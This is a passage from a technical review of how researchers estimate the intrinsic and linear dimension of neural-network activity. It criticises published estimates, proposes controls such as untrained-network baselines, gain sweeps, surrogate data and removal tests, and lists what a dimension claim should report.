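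The participation ratio and lFCI do not correlate on the decision tasks. Fadanni and colleagues explain this by saying that the ratio reflects how variance spreads over the whole cloud of points, while lFCI reflects local variation. This is plausible, but nearly all the lFCI values lie between 2 and 4, and some of the differences between them are probably estimation error, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect.

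### Does the dimension follow the task?

Fadanni and colleagues attribute the low values to the simplicity of the tasks. The response angle is the only variable a network must always encode. Switching this code on and off adds at least one more dimension, and further dimensions appear if the activity returns to zero by a different route.

The estimates fit this account reasonably well, but the expected values in the table are not independent of the data, because Fadanni and colleagues inferred them partly from the tasks and partly from the shape of the activity. In the delayed decision tasks, for example, time and response angle would give a dimension of 2, but the estimates were 3.5 to 4. They attribute the excess to the first stimulus, which the network must remember until the second arrives, so the paths leading to any one response spread out into a bundle.

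The matching tasks also require the network to remember the first stimulus, yet their dimension estimates were about 2.5. This may be because the second direction adds no new variable when it matches the first, and because the network only needs to remember one of two categories in the category tasks. But an explanation that fits estimates of both 2.5 and 4 for tasks that require remembering a stimulus makes weak predictions.

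The repeated networks all had the same number of units, activation function, noise level and training recipe, so their ten similar values show only that the result doesn't depend on a particular random draw of the initial weights. The result could still depend on the architecture or the training method. In the experiments on initial weight scale, both the gain and the activation function could affect the final dimension.

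For React-Go there is the more basic problem that even an untrained network can reach a dimension of 2. It can also produce the cone. Suppose all the recurrent weights are zero and the activity starts at zero when a stimulus with direction $\theta$ appears. With $\alpha$ = 0.2 and no noise, the state after $t$ steps is

$$\mathbf r_t = \left(1-0.8^{\,t}\right) f\!\left(U\mathbf u(\theta)+\mathbf b\right)$$

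As $\theta$ goes round the circle, the second factor traces a ring. The first factor grows from 0 towards 1, passing 0.89 after ten steps, so the states move out from zero towards the ring and form a cone. Time and angle identify each point on the cone, as they do in the trained network. Weak random recurrent weights would distort the cone but leave its dimension at 2, which is the $k+1$ limit when one angle varies.

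The high linear dimension doesn't require learning either. Capturing 95 percent of the variance in the bumps on a single input ring already takes seven principal components, so the seven dimensions that parallel analysis found in the trained network could largely reflect the width of the input bumps.

Training probably changes the activity in a way that doesn't affect its intrinsic dimension. A React-Go stimulus can appear on either of the two input rings. An untrained network would usually map the same direction on the two rings to different states, which would give two cones that share a tip. The rings are equivalent in this task, so a network that has learned this could merge the two cones into one. But two cones have the same intrinsic dimension as one. The main text of the study includes no untrained networks, so it doesn't show how much of the low intrinsic dimension was present before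 training.

### Why a delay makes the evidence stronger

In the delayed version of the Go task, the stimulus disappears and the network waits for a cue before responding, so the input during the delay contains no information about the stimulus's direction. A unit with no recurrent input keeps only about 0.001 percent of its activity after one second, which is far too little to distinguish from the noise. If states for different directions still form a ring at the end of the delay, the recurrent weights must be maintaining the ring. Random weights are unlikely to do this, because activity fades if they are weak and usually becomes chaotic if they are strong.

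Success on the task also sets a lower limit on dimension, because a network that can report any direction after the delay must have at least one continuous variable in its activity, whatever an estimator finds. A low estimate adds an upper limit, indicating that the network stores little else. In React-Go, the direction is still in the input when the network responds, so the lower limit is much weaker evidence of learning.

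But the published estimates lose some of this advantage by pooling activity from whole trials. An untrained network could reach a value of 2 from the stimulus period alone, even if it retained nothing through the delay. An estimate from only the end of the delay would be more informative. Time is then fixed, so the activity of a network that retains a direction should have a dimension of 1.

The category tasks would allow an even better test. After the first stimulus, the network only has to remember which half of the circle it was in. If the network discards the exact direction, its states late in the delay should gather around two points, which have an intrinsic dimension of 0. If it keeps the direction, they should form a ring. Because the stimuli vary continuously, we wouldn't expect two points from the input alone, so finding them would be good evidence that the network had learned the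 categories.

### Fully trained networks and reservoirs

A reservoir network keeps its random recurrent weights and trains only its output weights, so comparing it with a fully trained network on the same task might show what full training contributes. In a University of Padua bachelor's thesis, *Study of dimensionality in recurrent neural networks*, Gasparotto (2024) compared the two on the same 20 tasks, with 256 recurrent units in each network. The fully trained networks learned by backpropagation.

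The thesis reports reservoir results for two tasks. In the Anti task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the delayed decision task, it compares two successive stimuli in one modality and ignores the other modality. On whole trials of the Anti task, Two-NN initially estimated an intrinsic dimension of 12.4 for the fully trained network and 43.6 for the reservoir. On whole trials of the decision task, the initial estimates were 5.1 and 28.1. Gasparotto then thinned the data, as in decimation, and averaged the estimates on the plateau.

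| Task | Part of the trial | Fully trained | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti | Before the stimulus | 4.04 | 23.52 |
| Anti | From stimulus to cue | 3.80 | 26.37 |
| Anti | Response | 3.44 | 22.52 |
| Anti | Whole trial | 3.83 | 28.40 |
| Delayed decision | Before the stimulus | 1.82 | 38.45 |
| Delayed decision | From stimulus to cue | 2.02 | 12.22 |
| Delayed decision | Response | 1.96 | 24.29 |
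| Delayed decision | Whole trial | 2.06 | 15.98 |

On whole trials, the reservoir's dimension is about seven or eight times as high in both tasks. Two-NN tends to underestimate values this large, so the real difference may be greater. The reservoir receives the same kind of input, so the inputs and trial design evidently don't guarantee a low dimension.

It is much less clear that training the recurrent weights caused the difference. The fully trained networks used softplus units, whose activity is never negative, and had a bias and internal noise in each unit and a logistic output. The reservoirs used tanh units with no bias or internal noise, and had a linear output. Noise normally raises dimension, so its absence can't explain the reservoirs' higher dimension, but the different activation function might. The thesis also doesn't give the reservoirs' gain, which determines whether they are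 chaotic.

The reservoirs were also less accurate. On the Anti task their responses were in the right place but too narrow, and on the harder decision task their chosen direction was hard to identify. Because the comparison is between a low-dimensional network that solves the decision task and a high-dimensional one that largely fails at it, it doesn't show whether a network could solve that task with high-dimensional activity.

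The estimates from before the stimulus cast further doubt on what the numbers measure. The network has not yet seen a direction, but the reservoir's dimension is already 24 in one task and 38 in the other. Gasparotto attributes the high values to random recurrent weights that encode many variables besides those of the task. Before the stimulus, these extra variables can only be things like input noise, chaotic fluctuations and traces of the previous trial. Task variables also don't readily explain the fully trained network's value of 4.04 before the Anti stimulus, because hardly any have appeared by then.

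Gasparotto also expected harder tasks to have higher dimensions and found the opposite. The fully trained networks had values above 2 on the Go and Anti tasks and around 2 on most of the others. Three matching tasks are missing because the networks performed badly on them. Fadanni and colleagues' lFCI estimates reverse this order, with 2.41 for the Go family and 3.16 for decision making. Gasparotto suggests that Two-NN might miss dimensions on surfaces that aren't smooth. But Fadanni and colleagues found that Two-NN agreed with lFCI after decimation, so the choice of estimator may not fully explain the difference. Differences of about 1 between task families are weak evidence about complexity, since the two studies used almost the same networks and got opposite orders.

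### Classifying requests

Some theories predict the dimension of a network's activity before anyone measures it. A network that sorts text into $N$ classes computes one score per class and picks the highest. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest, so only $N-1$ differences matter. Earlier work on text classification found that networks accumulate evidence for the classes in a flat region with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. Because the region is flat, its intrinsic and embedding dimensions are equal.

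*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* tests this on requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather or a song. There are seven types of request, so the prediction is 6. In networks with 20 recurrent units, the embedding dimension at the 95 percent threshold was 4 for standard units and GRUs, and 5 for long short-term memory units (LSTMs), another design with learned gates. It also changed with the number of recurrent units and the size of the word representations, so the number of classes doesn't determine it.

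The lower counts are compatible with learning all seven classes. The final states formed seven distinct clusters, and in the GRU network that the paper examines most closely, each class's output weights pointed almost exactly at that class's cluster. Two dimensions could be enough for this, because if seven clusters lie evenly around a circle and each class's output weights point towards its own cluster, the right class gets the highest score for every state. The classes therefore need at most $N-1$ directions and can need fewer.

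The threshold can't explain the whole gap. If the variance were equal in all six directions, five would hold only 83 percent, and the count would be 6. A count of 4 means the other two directions hold little of the variance, perhaps because some types of request are similar. The paper also pools the states after every word, including early words that carry little information about the request, so the measurement matches the theory even less closely.

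A second experiment shows that a low dimension can reflect a failure to learn. A GRU network with 64 recurrent units classified questions about air travel. The evaluation had 16 classes, which set an upper limit of 15 on the dimension, but the measured dimension was only 9. Almost three quarters of the sentences in the dataset belong to a single class. The network was about 94 percent accurate overall, but many of the rare classes had merged into one dense region. It never correctly identified requests about meals, which had six training sentences. The dimension might well have been higher if the network had classified all the classes perfectly.

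### Tracking a hidden state

The expected dimension can be worked out more exactly for tasks that require predicting the next symbol in a sequence. A hidden Markov model generates such a sequence by moving at random between a few hidden states and emitting symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the current state, but can work out the probability of each state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, and it contains all the information from past symbols that helps predict future ones. The probabilities sum to 1, so with $S$ hidden states, the belief states lie in a flat region with $S-1$ dimensions.

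*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the symbols a, b and c. Before any symbol appears, the belief assigns each state a probability of one third. With the paper's parameters, a first "a" changes these probabilities to 85, 7.5 and 7.5 percent. A second "a" raises the first state to 97 percent, while a "b" instead changes the belief to about 36, 59 and 5 percent. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal pattern inside it. If a network stores these beliefs linearly, they span two linear dimensions, and their intrinsic dimension is at most 2.

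Riechers and colleagues trained standard recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to predict the next symbol. They looked for one linear map, plus a constant, that converts a network's activity into the correct belief after every sequence. For all four architectures, the map recovered the fractal pattern with little error, but the same procedure gave large errors for networks with random weights. This control, which the 20-task study lacks, shows that training produced the arrangement.

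However, this experiment doesn't measure the dimension of the activity. Each recurrent network had four layers of 64 units, and the map could use the activity of all 256 units. It would work equally well if the beliefs occupied two directions and unrelated activity filled another hundred. The result shows the learned structure is present, but not that it accounts for most of the variance.

The predicted dimension also depends on how the task is described. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate Bloch Walk, another process the networks were trained on, so counting hidden states doesn't give a finite dimension. A more general model, which uses mathematics from quantum theory, describes the same sequences with two-dimensional beliefs. The networks' activity fitted these beliefs much better than those of a 64-state hidden Markov approximation.

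### Five hidden processes at once

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, did count dimensions, on a task where two ways of storing the same beliefs lead to very different predictions. A small case shows the difference. Suppose two independent processes have two hidden states each, and the probabilities of their first states are $p$ and $q$. A network could store the pair $(p, q)$, which fills a flat square. Or it could store the probabilities of all four combinations:

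$$pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two numbers still determine the activity, so its intrinsic dimension is 2, but the embedding dimension is 3 because the product $pq$ bends the surface into a third direction.

Shai and colleagues ran five processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single symbol, so the data did not show that there were five. A belief about the state of one process has two dimensions. Storing the five beliefs separately therefore takes 10 linear dimensions, while storing them jointly takes 242, of which 135 hold 95 percent of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is at most 10 in both cases, so only the embedding dimension can show which form a network uses.

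Their main results are for transformers. Before training, about 100 components were needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. After training, 11 were enough, which is close to the number predicted if the network stores its beliefs about the five processes separately. In another experiment, they replaced some of the symbols with random ones. This makes the beliefs depend on one another, so storing them separately loses information that would improve the predictions. The transformers still dropped to about ten dimensions early in training, and they used more dimensions later if many symbols had been replaced. The low dimension early in training therefore came partly from a bias in the architecture or the training.

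Shai and colleagues repeated the analysis with recurrent networks. In small standard ones, 10 components held 95 percent of the variance, which matches the prediction for separate storage. This is stronger evidence of learned structure than a value of 2 in React-Go, because the prediction came before the measurement and the alternative was 135. But in larger networks the variance spread more gradually, and in LSTMs this began at smaller sizes. All the recurrent networks they tested still allowed a linear readout of the beliefs about all five processes, so a network can learn the structure of this task without having exactly the predicted dimension.

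## Tests that separate task structure from its rivals

Initial weights, training method, inputs and task can all lower the dimension of a recurrent network's activity, and the activity of a trained network reflects their combined effects. Separating these effects requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. This is hard in a brain but easy in a simulation, where an experimenter can run the same trials with different weights, or train networks on different tasks from the same initial weights.

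### The same network before training

The easiest test to run needs only a saved copy of the initial weights. The experimenter runs the untrained and trained networks on identical trials, with the same starting states and noise samples, and applies the same estimator to both. If the initial weights or the inputs explain the low value, the untrained network should have it too, but if training explains it, the value should differ between the two networks.

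Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units on two tasks. In one, a context cue determined which of two noisy signals the network had to add up over time and which it had to ignore. In the other, the network had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. In the trained networks, fewer than ten principal components explained over 95 percent of the variance. But this was already true before training, because of the scale of the initial weights, so the low count is not evidence that the networks had learned anything.

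A change in dimension after training doesn't show that the task caused it, because training on almost any target might change the dimension. A useful extra control is to train a second copy of the initial network on the same inputs, but with a target response that doesn't depend on them. Training can also rearrange the states without altering their dimension, as it may do in React-Go, so an unchanged value doesn't show that training did nothing.

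### A sweep of the initial gain

In a gain sweep, the experimenter multiplies one random weight matrix by several values of $g$ and trains each version in the same way on the same trials. The final dimension should rise with $g$ if the initial weights set it, but should be the same across networks that perform equally well if the task sets it. In the sweep of 500 memory networks described earlier, networks with larger initial weights had higher-dimensional activity after training, so the task was not the only influence.

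Perfect agreement across $g$ would not show that the task is responsible, because the training method is also the same in every network. Also, $g$ is only one property of the initial weights. According to *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), the dimension of activity in a broad class of random networks depends on the variance of the weights and on their effective rank, which counts the dominant rank-one components. A gain sweep changes the variance but not the effective rank.

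The initial size of the output weights can also affect dimension. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks on five tasks with small or large initial output weights. Networks with large output weights generally needed more principal components to reach 90 percent of the variance. Training increased the small output weights, but they remained much smaller than the large ones. A thorough sweep would therefore repeat the range of $g$ with at least two ranks and two output scales.

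### Varying the inputs and the task separately

Most experiments increase the number of input variables and task variables together, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Krause and colleagues trained networks on a sine-wave task with one to five inputs and an equal number of outputs, and the dimension of the activity rose as they added more of both. They saw a similar effect when they increased only the dimension of the inputs. So when the dimension of the activity rises with the complexity of a task, the change in the inputs may be the cause.

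A small memory experiment can separate the two. The network has 64 tanh units, with $\alpha$ = 0.2 and $g$ = 0.5, and starts every trial from rest. It receives two angles, A and B, simultaneously for 25 steps, each as a cosine and sine on its own pair of input channels. After a 75-step delay with no angle input, a go signal cues the network's response.

The first factor is the number of angles that vary between trials. When only A varies, B still appears at a fixed value, so the input strength stays the same. When both vary, the experimenter draws them independently. The second factor is whether the network must report neither angle (it only signals that the go cue has arrived), A alone, or both. The input weights stay at their random initial values because training them could disconnect B from the network.

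The table gives the intrinsic dimension across trials for a network that keeps only the information the task requires. Each intrinsic dimension is taken at a single moment, which removes time as a variable. The last column gives the linear dimension late in the delay if the network stores each angle on its own flat ring.

| Angles that vary | Angles to report | Before the stimulus | End of the stimulus | Late delay | Response | Linear dimension, late delay |
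|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the activity only reflected the inputs, and the network retained all of them, the late-delay values would be 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. If the initial weights determined the values, they wouldn't depend on what the network has to output. An untrained network with this gain would lose both angles in every condition.

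The dimension at any one moment can be at most the number of angles that vary, and the number the network outputs correctly sets a lower limit. Where the two numbers are equal, as in the second and fifth rows, correct performance already determines the late-delay dimension, so measuring it adds nothing. Only the other three rows can show whether a network discards angles it doesn't need for its output. Pooling activity over whole trials would hide whether it does, as in the delayed Go task.

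A value of 1 in the fourth row would show that the network had dropped B. It would not show why, because a network that stored both angles and reported only A would also solve the task. Noise, the optimiser or the architecture could have caused the network to drop B. One could test these by retraining the fourth-row network with each changed in turn.

A late cue makes the comparison stronger. Suppose both angles vary and a cue halfway through the delay indicates which one to report. Among trials with the same cue, the predicted dimension is 2 before the cue and 1 after it. The weights, training and stimuli are the same before and after the cue. A third cue, meaning "report both", should leave the dimension at 2, which would show that the drop isn't just a reaction to receiving a cue.

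### Compressed is not erased

The zeros and ones in the table depend on the scale at which dimension is measured. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, point out that smooth dynamics without new input never send two different states to the same state. In a noiseless network, the set of states therefore keeps its exact dimension through the whole delay. Even if the network shrinks the ring for B by a factor of a thousand, it is still a one-dimensional ring.

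This matters because neighbour-based estimators use ratios of distances, so shrinking all the distances equally doesn't change the estimate. In the untrained network above, the slowest-fading activity drops to roughly 0.04 percent of its size over 75 steps, but a noiseless simulation would still give an estimate of 1 or 2. The estimate also depends on the sample size. If A's ring has radius 1 and B's has radius 0.001, then with 200 trials, neighbouring points on A's ring are about 0.03 apart, far more than the width of B's ring, and the estimate is close to 1. With 10,000 trials the gap is about 0.0006, and the estimate starts to rise towards 2. One reasonable rule is to count an angle only if turning it through a full circle moves the state at least 5 percent as far as the same turn did at the end of the stimulus.

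Pellegrino and Chadwick avoid neighbours altogether. They compute how the state $\mathbf r$ moves when each input variable $v_i$ changes slightly, and collect the results in a matrix:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathbf r}{\partial v_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathbf r}{\partial v_j}$$

The sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest is a soft count of the variables that still affect the state. With two variables, the count is 2 if they move the state equally far in perpendicular directions, and 1 if only their difference matters.

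They applied this to a network that received two magnitudes in sequence and, after a delay, had to indicate which was larger. The count grew during the delay, when the network stored the magnitudes in perpendicular directions. By the time of the response, it had fallen to about 1, and the two magnitudes pushed the state in opposite directions, as expected if the network kept only their difference. The stimuli were absent throughout this change, so they can't explain it.

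Another of their networks is similar to the case in the fourth row of the table. It received two signals and a context cue, and had to report the sign of the relevant signal. Early in the trial, the network's state was about equally sensitive to both signals. Near the decision, it was much less sensitive to the irrelevant signal, although that signal was still arriving. For the fifth row, they trained a network to recall two angles in order, and its states formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, throughout the delay. They also proved that any network that recalls the angles correctly must have such a torus, which is the floor described above.

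Noise would normally break these limits, but in a simulation every trial can use the same sequence of random numbers, so the states again depend only on time and the input variables. However, a weak trace of B that is recoverable under this frozen noise may be unrecoverable under ordinary noise.

### Surrogate data

Neuroscientists cannot return a brain to its state before learning, so they often compare recordings with surrogate data instead. The simplest surrogates are the shuffled data used in parallel analysis. Shuffling removes the correlations between units, the order in time, and the link between activity and stimulus. Almost any connected network, even an untrained one, will look lower-dimensional than such data.

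In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham introduced a stricter baseline, called tensor maximum entropy, to test whether published findings about neural populations were by-products of simpler correlations.

1. Arrange the activity in a block with one axis for times, one for units and one for conditions, such as the different stimuli. Subtract the averages along each axis.
2. Compute three covariance matrices: between times, between units and between conditions.
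3. Find the probability distribution that has these means and covariances on average and is otherwise as random as possible.
4. Draw many surrogate blocks from it and apply the same analysis to each.

Because only means and covariances constrain the distribution, it is Gaussian. Along the eigenvectors of the three matrices, every coefficient is independent of the others and has variance

$$\frac{1}{a_i+b_j+c_k}$$

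where $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ belong to the $i$-th time pattern, the $j$-th unit pattern and the $k$-th condition pattern. The method adjusts these numbers until the three covariance matrices match.

An experimenter can also keep fewer covariances, and this choice determines what a dimension estimate can show. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three types of surrogate, which keep the covariances across times only, across times and units, or across all three axes.

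- Keeping only the time covariances gives a fair test of whether the participation ratio is lower than slow activity alone would make it.
- Keeping the unit covariances as well nearly fixes the participation ratio in advance, so comparing it with the surrogates is pointless. A nonlinear estimate can still differ. If the states for many angles form a flat ring at one moment, these surrogates scatter the points over a disc, and the intrinsic dimension rises from 1 to 2.
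- Keeping the condition covariances too brings the ring back. Neighbouring angles must again produce similar states, and each surrogate is an ellipse with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

A real ring would therefore pass the second test and fail the third. The ring could still be important, because training may have produced the condition covariances. Passing the second test wouldn't show learning, since an untrained network that receives an angle can also form a ring. Surrogates can rule out chosen correlations as a sufficient explanation for a low value, but they can't identify where the structure came from.

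The number of units also affects the test result. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 surrogates of this kind to test whether neural activity rotated more than its correlations would predict. Results that were significant for the whole neural population were no longer significant when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals. A small recording may therefore fail such a test only because it contains too few units.

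### Decoding and removal

A trained network that passes all these tests could still store the task variables in a few directions and compute its answer from others. Many studies check this by decoding, which means fitting a new readout to part of the activity after training and scoring its predictions.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, show why testing only the compressed coordinates is not enough. They trained a recurrent model to predict the behaviour of learners on a tutoring platform and compressed its hidden state to two coordinates. On learners held out from training, these coordinates reached 91.7 percent of the full hidden state's score on the response task. They then subtracted from the hidden state everything the two coordinates could predict, and the remaining activity still reached 91.5 percent of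 the full score. Without this second test, someone might have concluded that the model's knowledge of the task was two-dimensional.

Activity on a ring shows how both parts can score so well. Suppose it contains $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, plus weaker waves in $2\theta$ and $3\theta$. Without the first pair, the remaining waves still determine the angle, because $\theta = 3\theta - 2\theta$. A new readout can recover it even if the network's own output weights use only the first pair. Wu and colleagues showed with their readouts that both parts contain the information, but they never removed either part while the model was running, so the scores don't show which part the model uses.

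To test use, the experimenter has to interfere at every step and let the network carry on from the altered state:

$$\mathbf r_t \;\leftarrow\; \bar{\mathbf r} + VV^\top(\mathbf r_t-\bar{\mathbf r})$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions to keep, and $\bar{\mathbf r}$ is the average state. The weights and inputs stay the same. If a few leading directions are enough for the computation, the network should still perform well when it keeps only those. Removing them should make performance collapse if the computation depends on them.

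*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* reports a version of this test on its track-navigation networks, which needed far more components to perform the task well than to track location. The experimenters also held the first two components at chosen values to see whether the agent would behave as if it were somewhere else. The agent never stopped when the values came from locations far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they came from just before or inside the zone. So these two components control whether the agent stops, as well as correlating with its location.

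An intervention can also ruin performance simply by pushing the network into states it never normally visits. The experimenters checked for this when holding the sixth component fixed ruined performance. They found that the activity stayed on its usual manifold and single units stayed within their usual range, whereas multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far from its usual states. Removing random directions that carry the same share of the variance would be a further control.

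Removal tests show which activity a trained network's output depends on, but not whether training produced that activity, because an output fitted to an untrained network can depend on its activity just as much. A claim about learned structure therefore needs both removal tests and comparisons with the initial weights and inputs.

### Outputs outside the leading directions

The directions of activity with the most variance need not contain the output. Schuessler and colleagues trained networks to produce a rotating two-dimensional signal, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. With small output weights, the first two principal components of the activity reconstructed the output almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99). With large output weights, the first two reconstructed almost none of it ($R^2$ = 0.005), and a good reconstruction took eight. The activity had a similar dimension in the two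 networks, with four and five components holding 90 percent of the variance.

They call the first network aligned and the second oblique. The reason for the difference lies in the equation for a single output:

$$z = \rho\,\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf x\rVert$$

where $\mathbf w$ is the vector of output weights, $\mathbf x$ is the state and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Stable dynamics in the presence of noise require fairly large activity, so $\lVert\mathbf x\rVert$ can't shrink much. If it is 10 and the output should be 1, output weights of length 0.2 need a cosine of 0.5, but output weights of length 10 need a cosine of only 0.01. The main activity then has to be almost perpendicular to the output weights.

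In the oblique network, the leading components rotated in the same direction on clockwise and anticlockwise trials. Weaker components distinguished the two, so a plot of only the leading ones would wrongly suggest that the network hadn't learned the distinction. This is probably common, since the default settings of standard software give large output weights.

In an oblique network, activity in the leading components keeps the rotation going, although one can't read the output from it. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the network's state once, by the same distance, along either the output weights or a leading component. In the aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects. In the oblique network, a push along the output weights made the output jump, but it soon returned to its normal course, while a push along the first component permanently shifted the output's timing. Removing the leading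 components would therefore stop the process that generates the output, even though keeping only those components would lose the output itself.

Brain recordings also differ in how many components are needed to reconstruct the output. In monkeys turning a hand-operated pedal, the number of motor cortex components needed to reconstruct hand velocity was 70 to 80 percent of the number needed to capture 90 percent of the variance. When monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, the figure was only 3 to 6 percent in the two largest data sets. The experimenters had typically chosen the interface's output weights to match the leading components.

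### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues applied the removal test to the recurrent weights. They first rebuilt the weight matrix from its strongest rank-one pieces. In their example networks, restoring the original performance took 88 of the 100 pieces for the context task and 86 for the sine-wave task. Adding pieces didn't improve performance steadily. With 60 pieces, one network chose correctly on a certain kind of trial, but adding the 61st made it choose incorrectly. The extra piece changed the dynamics only slightly, but it did so at the start of the trial, when a small change decided the outcome.

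They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics. For a direction $\mathbf a$ of length 1, they remove from the weights everything that drives the units along $\mathbf a$:

$$\widehat W = W - \mathbf a\,(\mathbf a^\top W)$$

They measure how far this moves the state after one step, find the directions with the largest effect at many points along the network's average paths, and combine them. The leading combined directions are the operative dimensions. Column dimensions describe the input patterns the weights deliver, and row dimensions, found by a parallel procedure, describe the activity patterns the weights pick up.

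| Task | Strongest weight pieces | Operative column dimensions | Operative row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine-wave generation | 86 | 29 | 41 |

So most of the weight matrix is unnecessary for these tasks, although the size of each piece doesn't show whether it is needed. The operative dimensions also outnumber the principal components that hold 95 percent of the variance, of which there are fewer than ten, so a variance threshold would again miss directions that the network needs.

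These numbers are weaker evidence about learning than they may seem. Removing $\mathbf a$ causes a displacement proportional to $|\mathbf a\cdot W\mathbf r|$, so at each point the direction with the largest effect is that of the recurrent input $W\mathbf r$, and perpendicular directions have no effect there. The column dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input along the sampled paths. If the activity $\mathbf r$ spans few directions, so does $W\mathbf r$, whether or not training produced the low dimension. Krause and colleagues note that the number of operative dimensions is tightly linked to the dimension of the activity.

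The results also depend on the choice of sampling points. Random points in state space gave much poorer results, and average paths may pass through states that no single trial visits. But the method can show that a network uses separate parts of its weights for the two contexts, which the number of dimensions alone wouldn't show. Operative dimensions from one context worked poorly in the other, while those from trials with one choice worked comparatively well for the other choice.

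### Changing the geometry during training

Another test is to prevent a network from acquiring the structure in question. Pellegrino and Chadwick did this in their context task by adding a penalty that kept the state equally sensitive to the relevant and the irrelevant signal. The average error was 0.239, compared with 0.001 after ordinary training and 0.234 when the recurrent weights stayed random. In the reverse experiment, they first trained the recurrent weights only to compress the irrelevant signal, then froze them and trained the other weights on the task. The error was again 0.001.

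They conclude that the compression is both necessary and sufficient. The evidence for necessity is suggestive, but a penalty can also make training harder for unrelated reasons, and the errors varied widely between networks. The sufficiency result is less surprising than it sounds because the first stage's target specifies which signal matters in each context. That is a large part of the task, although they describe this stage as free of task information.

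### What to report

A reader can judge a dimension claim only if the report of it includes the following.

- The measure, with its threshold or settings, and whether it estimates intrinsic or linear dimension.
- The scale: the range of distances or neighbourhood sizes, the smallest spread that counts as a dimension, and any rescaling of the units.
- The sample size, as numbers of independent trials, time steps per trial and units.
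- The noise level during training and measurement, and whether trials shared the same random numbers.
- Whether the states are pre-activations or post-activations.
- The phase of the trial, and whether the analysis pooled different moments.
- The same measurement on the network before training, on networks with other initial gains and, for recordings, on surrogate data, with a note of which correlations the surrogates keep.
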